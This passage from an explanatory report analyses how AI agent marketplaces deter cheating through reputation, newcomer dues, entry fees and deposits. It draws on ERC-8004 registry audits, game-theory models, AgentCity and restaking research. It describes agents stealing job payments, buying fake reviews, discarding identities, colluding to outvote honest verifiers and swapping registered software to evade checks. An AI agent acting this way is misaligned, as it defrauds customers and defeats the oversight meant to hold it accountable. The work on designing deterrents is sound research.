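| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
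| Rated agents with no review left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Listing a service is a weaker test than providing one, so the shares in the third row probably overstate how many agents provide a service. Leaving out files that break the format misses few working agents, because counting the services they list raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%. Entries that start out empty tend to stay empty. Only 1% to 13% of agents, depending on the blockchain, gained a file after registration, and nearly all of those did so within a day.

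Having many agents under one wallet doesn't always mean they have one operator. On Ethereum the top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents, which looks like mass production. But on Base, an account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, much as a company might set up accounts for its customers. An auditor who counted by registering wallet would treat thousands of customers as one party.

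The registries have grown since. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 reviews on 3 August, but across 26 blockchains, so its totals are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which covered three. More identities does not necessarily mean more working agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations with little operation behind them, and the better evidence concentrated in a small group of agents.

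Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a rare case in which the number of people behind such names has been reported. Wiz, a cloud-security company, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that the site had about 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, or some 88 agents per owner. A few owners may account for most of the agents. Still, banning one agent would typically leave its owner with dozens of others, and R would be close to zero.

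The reviews matter to the audit because buying them is the most likely way to skip the lean period. Xiong and colleagues identified the wallet that first funded each reviewer's wallet, repeated this step back to the original source, and grouped reviewers who shared a source. They treated the same address on different blockchains as one party and ignored funding from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold and send money.

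The method shows where a wallet's first money came from, but not who controls the wallet now. Exchanges pay customers from ordinary wallets, so the method could group strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange. It could also group people who received a little starting money from the same platform. An operator who funds each wallet from a different source won't appear in any group. The 59.2% share on BNB Smart Chain also comes from a very small sample, 45 of 76 reviewers.

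For some groups, the reviewers' behaviour makes it much more convincing that one operator controls them. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of all the reviews there, and gave a score of 70 in 73.2% of them. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 wallets to one operator who had paid them through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions, so they seem unlikely to be 80 separate satisfied customers. The funding rule skips wallets paid by a contract, so Xiong and colleagues found this group only because they also traced the operators behind contracts.

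A flag also doesn't show the reviewer's motive. Among agents that still had other reviews after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11.0 points on Ethereum, rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed on Base. So the flagged reviewers had been pushing scores up on Ethereum, but not on the other two chains. Some of the flagged reviews may be automated filler, or an attempt to make a registry look busy.

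Many agents are left with no score at all. The last row of the table comes from the detailed results, but the paper's summary gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the same measure, so the figures are reliable only as rough shares at best. Those shares are about a sixth of the rated agents on Ethereum, three-quarters on BNB Smart Chain and seven-eighths on Base. If the flags are broadly right, most of the rated agents on the two larger registries have no record that a customer should count.

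Counting only reviews that cite a payment doesn't help customers at present, because the registry never checks the claim. Of the 770 reviews on Base that cited one, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for reviews that cited no payment. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

These measurements allow a rough audit of a market that relied on ERC-8004 scores alone. The registry does little to raise p, because hardly any reviews are tied to a job and none of the three blockchains had a working registry of independent checks during the study. R depends on what customers look at. If they trust the displayed average, the median agent can repair its standing with one review for a few cents or less, so R is almost nothing. If they ignore the average and rely on their own dealings, a cheat has to win them back one at a time, and R could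 be large. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether false scores bring in customers.

G is small for now. Among agents on Base with attributable payments, the median had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. Both figures leave out payments through escrow and payments to wallets that several agents share, so the true sums are higher. Even so, a typical agent has very little to steal. Low takings may do more than the market's rules to keep agents honest, and by Gatta and colleagues' argument, that protection weakens as trade grows.

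The data cover empty names and doubtful reviews, not whitewashing. Measuring whitewashing would require starting from agents that cheated and checking whether their owners registered new ones. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers through their first funding, and the same method could trace owners, though it would have the same blind spots.

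## Setting terms for newcomers: dues and entry fees

When an audit shows that cheats lose too little by starting again under a new identity, a market can impose newcomer dues or an entry fee. Dues are worse terms that every new identity must accept for a while, and an entry fee is paid in money. Either one also falls on genuine newcomers, because the market can't tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick worked out how heavy the dues have to be, and how much a market in which almost everyone is honest loses by imposing them.

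### A game between strangers

Their model has M players in each period. Chance sorts them into pairs, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. One player's earnings are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

In a market, cooperating could mean delivering the promised work, and defecting could mean taking the money and sending worthless work. A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two strangers who will never meet again both defect and earn nothing. Each defection also lowers the pair's combined earnings by 1, from 2 when both cooperate to 1 when one defects and 0 when both do.

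At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrive. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can see what each identity has done, but any player can take a new identity for free and then looks exactly like a new arrival. Friedman and Resnick score an arrangement by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if nobody does. They consider only equilibria, in which no player gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it.

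### Punishing the offender, or everybody

If names are permanent, a mild rule can keep everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who kept the rule last period, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 now, but with probability 1 − α it is still in the market next period, when its partner defects and it loses 2. Cheating brings no net gain as long as 2 × (1 − α) is at least 1, which means α is at most a half.

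This rule fails when names are free. An agent can cheat, earn 2, drop its name, and meet a partner who cooperates because the agent looks like a newcomer. It can repeat this every period.

One way around this is to punish everybody, with all players defecting forever once anyone has defected. Changing names gives no protection because every name is punished, and if nobody makes mistakes, everyone cooperates. But a player may press the wrong key, or lose a network connection and appear to have quit a losing game. A single mistake ends cooperation for good, so with any error rate above zero the long-run average payoff is 0. A malicious player could also end cooperation on purpose.

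Players could punish for a few periods and then forgive, but this fails in a large market. Suppose 10,000 players each slip once in a thousand moves. An average period will have about ten slips, and only about one period in 22,000 will have none, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

### Paying your dues

Friedman and Resnick found that a different convention, "paying your dues", is stable. It divides identities into entrants, which have no history, and veterans. Players of the same type cooperate with each other. When a veteran meets an entrant, the entrant cooperates, but the veteran defects in some periods, chosen by a random signal that everyone can see. The convention allows these defections, so the veteran keeps its good standing. A player who defects at any other time loses its standing and does best to start again as an entrant.

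The dues need to be just heavy enough that a veteran would rather keep its name. A veteran who cheats gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still there next period, when it has to play as an entrant. If dues are payable in that period, this costs it 2 when it meets a veteran, because it earns −1 instead of 1. It costs 1 when it meets an entrant, because a veteran would have taken 2 and it now earns only 1. Veterans make up a share 1 − α of the players and entrants a share α, so the average cost is 2 × (1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. If dues are payable in a share q of periods, cheating doesn't pay when

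(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1

The smallest q that works is therefore 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)). With α at 0.1 this is 1 / 1.71, so veterans must exploit newcomers in about 58% of periods.

Apart from mistakes, the only defections left are those of veterans against entrants. A player is a veteran with probability 1 − α, meets an entrant with probability α, and then defects with probability q. Multiplying the three gives α / (2 − α). Each defection destroys 1, so the average payoff is

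1 − α / (2 − α)

For α = 0.1 this is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.947. The newcomer pays dues at the start, so it expects to earn slightly less than zero in its first period. It expects about 1.06 in each later period, when it sometimes collects dues itself. Over an average stay of ten periods it earns 9.47 instead of 10.

The cost rises quickly when players don't stay long:

| Average stay | α | Periods with dues | Average payoff |
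|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 0.01 | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10 periods | 0.1 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 4 periods | 0.25 | 76% | 0.857 |

If α goes above about 0.38, the formula for q gives more than 1. Players would still gain by cheating even if veterans exploited every newcomer they met, because too few cheaters would stay long enough to be punished. An identity that lasts for only two jobs is too short-lived to build up a useful record.

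### Why no arrangement does much better

Dues punish genuine newcomers who have done nothing wrong. This seems wasteful, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better than 1 − α / (2 − α) when α is below 0.3, errors are rare and the population is large.

Veterans must on average be better off than newcomers, by enough to stop a player from cheating and coming back as a newcomer. The proof shows that a large market can't avoid this gap by treating newcomers badly only after periods with a lot of cheating, so that the dues fall mostly on cheats. When some players defect by mistake in every period, one more defection hardly changes the total, so it hardly changes how the market treats newcomers in the next period. Nearly every cheat can therefore expect the usual treatment of newcomers, which has to be bad enough to deter cheating.

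The most efficient way to create the gap between veterans' and entrants' payoffs is for veterans to defect against entrants. Every defection lowers the total payoff by 1, whoever commits it. When a veteran exploits an entrant, the entrant loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the gap widens by 3. When two entrants exploit each other, each loses 1 and no veteran gains anything. In any equilibrium that comes close to the best score, nearly all defections must therefore be by veterans against entrants. Within the model, this makes "slow start" schemes, in which entrants play for small stakes at first, less efficient than a transfer to veterans.

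In a group small enough that most periods pass without a slip, players could do noticeably better by waiving the dues after each period without one. Friedman and Resnick also assume that the public record catches every defection. If it missed one in five, then by the same calculation dues would have to be a quarter higher, and the average payoff for α = 0.1 would fall to about 0.934.

### Sixty-three unpaid jobs

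Dues were common in the online markets of the time. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship immediately to an established buyer, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would send one in return.

In the running example, the 30 unpaid jobs are unplanned dues imposed by wary customers. They are too low to deter the $500 theft. The audit found that, with no deposit and an 80% chance of detection, the theft becomes unprofitable only at 63 unpaid jobs. Working 125 jobs at half pay would also be enough.

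An honest newcomer also has to do 63 jobs for nothing, giving up $630. That is about 6% of its potential income if its agent does 1,000 jobs in total, but 63% if it does only 100. An operator who needs an agent for 50 jobs would never earn anything. As in the model, turnover matters because dues take a larger share of potential income from agents that leave sooner.

Long dues also have a weakness that doesn't appear in the model, where dues last only one period. An agent partway through its dues has little to lose. After 50 unpaid jobs, starting again would cost the agent $500 in repeated work, so its expected loss is $400 and a $500 theft still pays. On its first day, the agent risks only the 5-cent fee. The market therefore can't safely give a newcomer access to amounts near $500 until the dues are complete. It could raise the agent's access by up to $8 for each unpaid job, which is 80%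 of the $10 the agent would have to earn again. A market with long dues needs low early stakes, even though they may be inefficient in the model.

It also matters who receives the dues. A long registration form takes up the newcomer's time and benefits nobody, whereas free work is a transfer to customers, so the market as a whole may lose little by it. But customers who can choose may go to newcomers for the free work and leave established agents idle, which shrinks the advantage that the dues are meant to protect. This can't happen in the model, which matches partners at random.

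### Entry fees

With an entry fee, newcomers pay money instead of being treated badly. The market charges every new identity a fee F, and everyone then cooperates with newcomers, so no value is lost to exploitation. If the market shares the fees among existing players, each can expect to get back what it paid. When players are alike, this is fully efficient. It also avoids the need for a judge, which a deposit requires to decide when its owner forfeits it.

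The same reasoning determines how large the fee must be. Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* studies players who copy their partner's last move and cooperate with strangers. It shows that cheats who change names after every game can't spread if the fee for a new name exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the chance of another round. In Friedman and Resnick's game with α = 0.1, the threshold is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11.

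If the market shares entry fees among its current players, some may stay only to collect them. People eventually get bored and leave, but an idle software agent costs almost nothing to keep registered, so an operator could leave agents in the market indefinitely and collect a share of every newcomer's fee. Players who know they will leave early also lose money, because they won't be there long enough to recover their own fee from later entrants. The market can avoid both problems by keeping the fees or giving them to charity, but then nobody who joins gets their fee back.

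An entry fee hurts poor newcomers more than wealthy ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, α is 0.1, so a lifetime of perfect cooperation is worth 10. A fee of F hurts poor players by F, but it hurts wealthy players, who value money a hundredth as much, by only 0.01 × F. The poor will join only if the fee is no more than 10, and a fee of 1.11 is enough to keep them honest. The wealthy stay honest only if 0.9 × 0.01 × F is at least 1, which requires a fee of at least 111, about eleven times what a poor player could ever hope to earn in the market. No single fee can therefore admit the poor and also deter the wealthy from cheating.

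The same problem arises when players value money equally but have different amounts to gain. A $625 fee would make the $500 theft unprofitable in the running example, but it would turn away a hobbyist whose agent might earn $400 in total and do little to deter an operator who could steal $5,000. Friedman and Resnick point out that heavier dues have the same problem. They prefer an identity that each person can obtain only once, which deters rich and poor alike.

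### What happened to newcomers in file-sharing models

Other researchers tested newcomer penalties in models of file-sharing networks, where free-riding was severe. Feldman and Chuang's *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* cites measurements of the Gnutella network in which about 70% of users shared no files in 2000 and 85% in 2005.

In Feldman and colleagues' model of free-riding and whitewashing, each user has a fixed level of generosity and shares files only if it exceeds the current cost of sharing, which is 1 divided by the fraction of users who contribute. If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum of 5, the network can settle with about 72% of users contributing. With a maximum of 8, it can reach 85%. With a maximum below 4, no level of sharing is stable, because each user who stops raises the cost for the rest until nobody shares. Such a network has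 to penalize free-riders, which gives them a reason to whitewash.

Feldman and colleagues tried penalizing all newcomers so that users would have no reason to whitewash. Performance suffered significantly only when users came and went quickly, which agrees with Friedman and Resnick's formula.

The penalty can also go wrong in networks with little turnover, depending on what users know about one another. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulation of 100 users, starting with equal numbers of users who always helped, users who never helped, and users who helped others in proportion to what those others had given. A user who received a file gained 7 and the supplier lost 1. Users tended to switch to whichever strategy was scoring best, and those who never helped changed names after every transaction.

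Cooperation failed completely when the reciprocating users helped every stranger. When they refused every stranger, it survived only if all users could see a shared record of who had helped whom and some users in the starting population helped unconditionally. Without the shared record, two reciprocating users who met as strangers refused each other and held the refusal against each other afterwards. The unconditional helpers were needed because someone had to help first.

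The most successful policy based the treatment of strangers on how recent strangers had behaved. A user helped a stranger with a probability equal to the services strangers had recently provided divided by the services they had consumed. If strangers had provided five and consumed five, the next stranger was certain to get help. If two more strangers then took without giving, the probability fell to about 70%. This policy did as well as refusing all strangers until turnover reached about 10% of users per transaction, and it also worked when users relied only on their own experience.

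Simulations of a policy that treats newcomers well when few of them cheat don't disprove Friedman and Resnick's limit, because they tested different conditions. The simulated users copied successful strategies in a population of only 100, whereas the theorem covers rational players in a market so large that one cheat can't affect how others treat strangers. In a big agent market, an operator could whitewash while strangers were in good standing, and the next newcomers would be treated worse as a result.

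In a second model from Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, the loss from caution appears much higher than 5%. Users who discriminate by record beat whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time. Once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to how often users help strangers, so a population that helps them 40% of the time gets 40% of the payoff it could. The threshold of a half depends on how many users start with good records. The heavy loss seems to come from how the model keeps those records. A user who turns a stranger away out of caution gets a bad mark, and others then refuse that user. Under Friedman and Resnick's convention, a veteran who exploits a newcomer at the permitted time stays in good standing. A market that wants cautious members should therefore avoid giving them bad marks for turning strangers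 away.

### Software that can wait

Dues deter only if they cost the payer something, and an operator who can run a second copy of its agent to do the unpaid work loses almost nothing. At $1 of computing per job, 63 unpaid jobs cost the operator $63, and the expected loss from the theft is about $50. The dues would have to last 625 jobs to cost the operator $625. A human freelancer in the same market would give up $6,250 in pay over those 625 jobs.

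The operator can also pay many sets of dues at once. Twenty copies working in parallel finish their dues as quickly as one, at a total cost of $1,260, and their accounts could then take $10,000 between them in one evening. A waiting period is even weaker, because if a market trusts accounts that are a year old, an operator can register a thousand today and do nothing until then. The empty names that fill the ERC-8004 registries age at no cost to their owners.

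Dues still work against software if they cost the operator real money for each account. Cash fees do, and so do discounts on paid jobs if the operator could otherwise have sold that work at full price. A market could also limit the number of jobs open to newcomers, so that fifty new accounts would compete with one another for the same work, but honest newcomers would have to wait in the same queue.

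Patient agents can also build a good record and then exploit it. In simulations by Feldman and colleagues, some users kept their names but switched from helping to taking. When others counted a user's entire history, cooperation held until one user made this switch after about 600 rounds. It scored well, others copied it, and cooperation collapsed. When others counted only recent conduct, cooperation stayed high. But a record based on recent conduct is also quick to build, which makes an account easier to replace.

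### Refusing unknown agents outright

Some companies have refused unknown agents instead of charging them dues. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would restrict AI agents on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators, according to CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Travellers can still use AI to research a trip, but a human has to make the booking. Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, cites trade-press reports that United has reserved the right to cancel bookings made by agents without notice, although it will honour those made before the announcement. Agents can operate with United's permission, but the airline had no such agreements in place.

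United's stated reasons had little to do with whitewashing. It warned that customers who share passwords with an assistant could expose their data, and that the assistant might make unwanted purchases or spend their frequent-flyer miles. It also argued that software can't declare at check-in that a bag contains no explosives. United may also have had a commercial motive. UA.News' *United Airlines to restrict flight bookings via AI agents* reports that the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, didn't want another intermediary between United and its customers.

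Feldman and Chuang's second model suggests why a ban is attractive. Refusing every stranger always defeats whitewashers, since a new name gets them nothing. In the model it also reduces the average payoff to zero, because nobody can ever build a record. United avoids that because its human customers keep booking, and for now agents bring little business anywhere. According to Uber figures reported by UA.News, agents placed 504 of the 320 million rides and deliveries completed in Halloween week, or about one in 635,000. A ban will lose more business if that share grows.

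Unlike dues, a ban also gives newcomers no way to earn acceptance through good behavior. A newcomer that pays its dues becomes a veteran, but an agent that United refuses can behave perfectly elsewhere for a year and still be refused. It gets in only if a company that United already trusts vouches for it or signs a contract.

The ban also depends on spotting the agent. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by a company that sells digital credentials, describes a traveller called Sarah who gives her assistant the login to her airline account. When someone redeems 120,000 of her miles, the airline can't tell whether it was Sarah, her husband, the assistant or a thief. Blocking agents would keep out the hijacker's agent, but also Sarah's. Michael Zureik, an adviser to the company, predicted that such bans would be short-lived, though the company stands to gain if airlines ask for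 credentials instead.

Amazon has blocked Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it. Delta lets agents book through a customer's own account and holds the customer responsible for what the agents do. Delta can accept agents it has never seen before because the customer has a name, a payment card and a frequent-flyer balance, which are all harder to replace than an agent.

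## Setting the size of a deposit

In the audit of the running example, a $325 registration fee would make the $500 theft unprofitable. A $325 deposit would do the same if the market takes all of it from any thief it catches, because a caught thief is $325 worse off either way. An honest agent loses the fee for good but gets the deposit back when it leaves, so the deposit costs it only the use of the money in the meantime. If its operator could have earned 10% a year on that money, a year's deposit costs $32.50. A hobbyist who expects to earn $400 over that year would lose most of it to the fee but would keep more than nine-tenths of it with the deposit.

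The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a bond of this kind for police and other officials in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). On appointment, officials would deposit a sum equal to what they could gain from corruption. They would receive the interest as extra salary and get the deposit back as a pension unless they were dismissed for corruption. Because of the interest, an honest official would lose nothing by posting the bond.

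### The smallest deposit that works

Theft doesn't pay when p × (R + f × B) ≥ G. Solving this for B gives the smallest deposit that works:

B = (G / p − R) / f

For theft to break even on average, a caught thief has to lose G / p, which in the example is $500 / 0.8 = $625. A caught thief already loses $300 by starting again, so the deposit has to cover the other $325. If the market takes only a third of the deposit, f is 1/3 and the deposit has to be three times as large, or $975. If the formula gives a negative number, the re-entry loss is enough to deter theft and the market needs no deposit. The formula assumes that the market can still take the deposit when the theft is discovered.

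Taking a third of the deposit is no more lenient than taking all of it, because the thief forfeits $325 either way, and so does an honest agent that the market convicts by mistake. It also locks up three times as much money. Partial forfeiture makes more sense in a market that fines agents and lets them carry on, because some of the deposit is left to cover the next offence. But an agent that keeps its account and its customers doesn't suffer the re-entry loss, so the deposit would have to be 3 × $625 = $1,875.

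The answer changes a good deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|
| One $500 job, established account, full forfeiture | $325 |
| The market takes only a third of the deposit | $975 |
| The market catches 40% of thefts instead of 80% | $950 |
| A second copy of the agent can do the 30 unpaid jobs, so R is $30 | $595 |
| New account with nothing to lose | $625 |
| Year-old account that could steal $1,500 and would lose $600 by starting again | $1,275 |
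| Ten $500 jobs at once | $5,950 |

The year-old account needs a deposit almost four times as large as before, because the amount it could steal has grown faster than its re-entry loss. A long record therefore doesn't always justify a smaller deposit. A new account needs $625 because it has nothing else at stake, but an operator who posts that much can safely take a $500 job on the first day. Under newcomer dues alone, the operator would first have to do 63 unpaid jobs.

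### Ten jobs at once

An agent that holds ten such jobs at once can steal $5,000. A deposit of ten times $325, or $3,250, is too small to deter this. The agent has only one account to lose, so the $300 re-entry loss counts once, and the expected loss is 0.8 × ($300 + $3,250) = $2,840. The deposit should be $5,000 / 0.8 − $300 = $5,950.

This assumes the market catches either all ten thefts or none. If each victim had an independent 80% chance of noticing, the market would almost certainly catch at least one theft, and a deposit of about $4,700 would be enough. But a thief can pick jobs where the thefts would go unnoticed for the same reason, so the larger deposit is safer.

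The operator could also spread the ten jobs over ten accounts. Each would need a deposit of only $325, or $3,250 in all, which reduces the total deposit by $2,700. The reduction is justified if the operator would really lose $300 by replacing each account. If copies of the agent can do the unpaid jobs for $30 an account, ten thefts bring in $5,000 and cost 10 × 0.8 × ($30 + $325) = $2,840 on average, leaving the operator with an average profit of $2,160.

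A market can close this gap by leaving R out of the formula and setting the deposit at G / (p × f). At full forfeiture, that is $1.25 for every dollar an account could take. The total is then $6,250 whether the operator uses one account or ten, so nobody gains by opening more accounts. However, the operator of a single account posts $300 more than necessary.

The deposit has to scale with exposure, the total value a participant could take at any one moment, and the number of identities shouldn't affect it. Under a flat deposit per account, an operator with fifty idle accounts has to post fifty times as much as one who holds fifty customers' money in a single account.

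### The stakes in AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a blockchain market where agents bid for tasks and vote on how to divide the work, while humans settle disputes and set the basic rules. The market requires two deposits. An agent locks up 1,000 units of the market's currency to register, and gets them back if it leaves with no work outstanding. When it wins a job, it also locks up a task stake, which the market returns once the work passes its checks.

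The task stake must be large enough that detection probability × stake × share forfeited exceeds the profit from cheating. This is the formula above with R set to zero, so splitting does not reduce the required stake. In the running example, the stake would have to be a little over $625.

The same design also lists flat forfeitures. An agent loses 50 units for missing a deadline, 100 if its task fails after a monitoring system has frozen it, and 500 for running different software from what it registered. It loses its whole stake if it is to blame when an entire project fails. A flat 500 may deter an agent that could make 300 by swapping its software, but not one that could make 5,000. The condition is only useful if the forfeitures grow with the size of the job.

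Ruan and Zhang also estimate how often different checks would catch different offences. Comparing digital fingerprints of the output would catch a swapped output almost every time, but would miss a result with the right format and the wrong meaning. Human reviewers would catch such a result 70% to 90% of the time, so with full forfeiture and no re-entry loss, the stake must be 1.1 to 1.4 times the gain. With the fingerprint check alone, p is close to zero for such a result, so no stake is large enough.

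A designer must therefore find the offence with the largest G / p, which may not be the one with the largest G. Suppose the agent in the running example could also save $200 by doing a job carelessly, and the market detected only one such case in five. Deterring that offence would take a loss of $200 / 0.2 = $1,000, so the deposit would have to be $700, more than twice what the $500 theft requires.

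For valuable tasks, AgentCity has three agents do the same work and accepts a result that two of them agree on. On the middle estimate, each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle falsification. If one of the three cheats, the two honest agents catch it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, so the deposit has to be about 1.3 times the gain from cheating. If the market took only a third of the deposit, the deposit would have to be four times the gain. If two of the three cheat together, they outvote the honest agent and are never caught, so no deposit can deter them. Both may belong to one operator using two identities, so a market that relies on agents to check one another can't make up for Sybil attacks by requiring larger deposits.

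The registration stake is supposed to discourage Sybil attacks. An operator who wants 50 identities to flood the voting has to lock up 50,000 units. The operator gets the money back, so at 10% a year the lock-up costs about 417 units for a month, though Ruan and Zhang treat the full 50,000 as the cost of the attack. The stake keeps out operators who can't raise the money, but each agent has one vote however much it has staked, so an operator with spare capital can have 50 votes almost for free.

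The humans who judge disputes also post stakes. On a panel of five, each judge stakes a fifth of the project's value, and four must agree before the panel can take another judge's stake. Bribing four judges would cost at least 80% of the project's value, or somewhat less for some other panel sizes. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery is irrational, but that is true only if the briber can steal less than the bribes cost. Someone who paid 80% of the project's value in bribes and stole the whole project would still gain a fifth of its value.

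None of this has been properly tested. Ruan and Zhang ran a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, and describe the main experiments, with 50 to 1,000 agents, as still in progress. They call all their claims hypotheses. The planned experiments replace the human judges with a fixed decision rule and leave out owners who deliberately tell an agent to cheat.

### Dividing one deposit among many identities

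Some forfeiture rules reward an operator for splitting a deposit. Suppose a market never takes the first $100 of a deposit, in order to protect small operators. An agent that holds $600 in one account and cheats loses $500. If it spreads the same money and the same cheating evenly over six accounts, it loses nothing. Any rule that takes a smaller share from small deposits than from large ones has this weakness. If a rule takes the same share of every deposit, splitting makes no difference, as long as all the identities join in the offence.

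*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies splitting in systems where it can involve large sums. In restaking, an operator who has staked money to help run a blockchain pledges the same stake to additional services, such as data feeds or links between blockchains. An attack on a service succeeds if the attackers hold a large enough share of the stake behind it.

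They distinguish two kinds of Sybil attack. In a Type I attack, one of the attacker's identities attacks while the others stay out to keep their stakes safe. Suppose an attacker has 200 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and needs only 100 ETH to attack a service. Under a single identity, all 200 ETH would be at risk, but if the attacker splits the stake equally between two identities and attacks with one, it can lose at most 100 ETH. In a Type II attack, several of the attacker's identities attack together, hoping the rule will punish several small offenders less than one large one.

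Chitra and colleagues compare two rules that take only part of an attacker's stake. Under the marginal rule, each attacker keeps an amount equal to the surplus, which is the attackers' combined stake minus what the attack needed. In their example, an attacker with a stake of 1.5 carries out an attack that needs 1.33, so it loses 1.33 and keeps 0.17. The attacker gains nothing by holding stake back, since it already keeps whatever the attack didn't need. But if it splits its stake among three identities that all attack, each keeps 0.17, and the total loss falls to 1.00.

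The multiplicative rule takes the same fraction of every attacking stake, so splitting an attack among several identities doesn't reduce the penalty. It also discourages an attacker from holding stake back if the attackers share the loot in proportion to the stake they used. In the same example, an attacker that uses its full stake of 1.5 against two services forfeits 1.40. If it uses only 1.4, it forfeits 1.36 but gets a smaller share of the loot, so its profit falls from 1.00 to 0.97 when each service yields loot of 2.

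That protection depends on the amount of loot and how the attackers share it. Chitra and colleagues state a theorem that no rule can remove the incentive for both kinds of attack in every situation. Their abstract applies this to all slashing rules, but the theorem covers only rules that meet three conditions. First, splitting a stake among identities that behave identically must not change the total forfeited. Second, the attackers must not have more stake left after the forfeiture than the attack requires. Third, each attacker must lose between nothing and its whole stake.

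If a penalty rule treats identities separately, for example by giving each one an allowance, attackers have a reason to split their stake across several identities. To prevent this, the penalty must depend only on the total stake in the attack. But such a rule can't penalize stake kept out of the attack. An attacker that hits two services pays the higher of their two penalty rates on all the stake it commits, so it may save more in penalties by holding some stake back than it gives up in loot.

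According to the printed proof, holding back pays if the loot at the second service is large enough, but in the proof's formula more loot makes holding back less attractive. The 200 ETH example is still sound, and it shows that the simplest rule, which takes everything from the attacking identity, fails against Type I attacks. It is less certain that every other rule must fail somewhere.

Approving identities before admitting them limits how many an attacker can use against one service. Chitra and colleagues argue that an attacker can still split its stake across other services that have already approved it.

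The two kinds of attack are not equally worrying for a market in agents. If each account has to hold a deposit that covers its own exposure, an operator does no harm by keeping other money in other accounts, because the thief's account loses enough by itself to make the theft unprofitable. Holding money back is dangerous only if the market relies on that money, for example by trusting an operator who has $10,000 in total deposits with $8,000 in one account. A market that uses a constant share and sets deposits by exposure can handle both kinds of attack in this simple setting, where each theft involves one account and its own customers.

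### One deposit behind many promises

Restaking also lets a single deposit support more promises than it can cover. Suppose an agent works in three markets and shows each of them the same $625 deposit, which is large enough to deter a $500 theft in any one market. The agent can steal $500 from each market in one evening and take $1,500, but the markets can take the $625 only once. Even if the markets are certain to catch the agent, and it also loses $300 in each market by starting again, it loses $1,525 in total, barely more than it gained. At an 80% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $1,220, so the thefts are profitable.

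In the model that Chitra and colleagues start from, an attack is worthwhile when the combined loot from all the attacked services exceeds the attackers' total stake. A service can therefore be unsafe even if the stake behind it exceeds what attackers could take from that service alone. To check whether it is safe, its operator has to know every other promise that the same stake supports. Alternatively, each promise can have its own reserved part of the deposit, which no other customer or market can count, but this removes the saving that made sharing a deposit attractive.

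Sharing a stake can also spread damage, because if one service takes part of it, the others that rely on it have less protection. Chitra and colleagues cite Durvasula and Roughgarden, who found that extra collateral can keep attacks unprofitable even when failures spread from one service to another.

Uneven protection gives attackers another reason to split a stake across identities. Chitra and colleagues modelled networks in which attackers choose services at random. If all services have similar protection, splitting doesn't help, because the extra attempts don't make up for each one being weaker. If some services are much weaker than others, it can help. Suppose a stake of 50 is enough to attack half the services successfully, and the others can withstand 100. One identity with 100 succeeds half the time, but two identities with 50 each have a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. (The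 general proof relies on an approximation in which even an identity with no stake has a small chance of success, but the example doesn't need it.) A high average deposit in a market therefore can't make up for a few badly covered services.

### Who can afford the deposit

Exposure can be much larger than income. An agent doing ten $10 jobs earns $100, but it needs a deposit of $5,950 if each job lets it steal $500. Locking up that sum for the day it takes to do the jobs costs the operator only about $1.60 at 10% a year, but a small operator may not have $5,950. A large company can easily post it, so deposits favour large operators over small ones that are just as honest.

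A small operator could borrow the deposit or pay an insurer to post it. If the agent then cheats, the deposit still compensates the victims, but the lender or insurer bears the first loss. The deposit deters the operator only if the lender or insurer can recover the money, which requires knowing who the operator is. A market can also reduce the amount at risk in each job. In the running example, an agent that could never take more than $240 at once would need no deposit, because its re-entry loss would be enough to deter it.

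Wealth matters in a different way for attackers. If the gain and the loss are both money, a rich thief and a poor one face the same odds. Stealing $500 and forfeiting $625 four times out of five gains neither of them anything on average. But a rich attacker may want something else. A company that would gain $50,000 from a rival market's collapse could treat a forfeited deposit as a business expense. The formula still applies, but G now includes benefits that the market can't observe, and the exposure of a single account is a poor guide to their size. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who accepts the financial loss can keep misbehaving until the market catches the agent.

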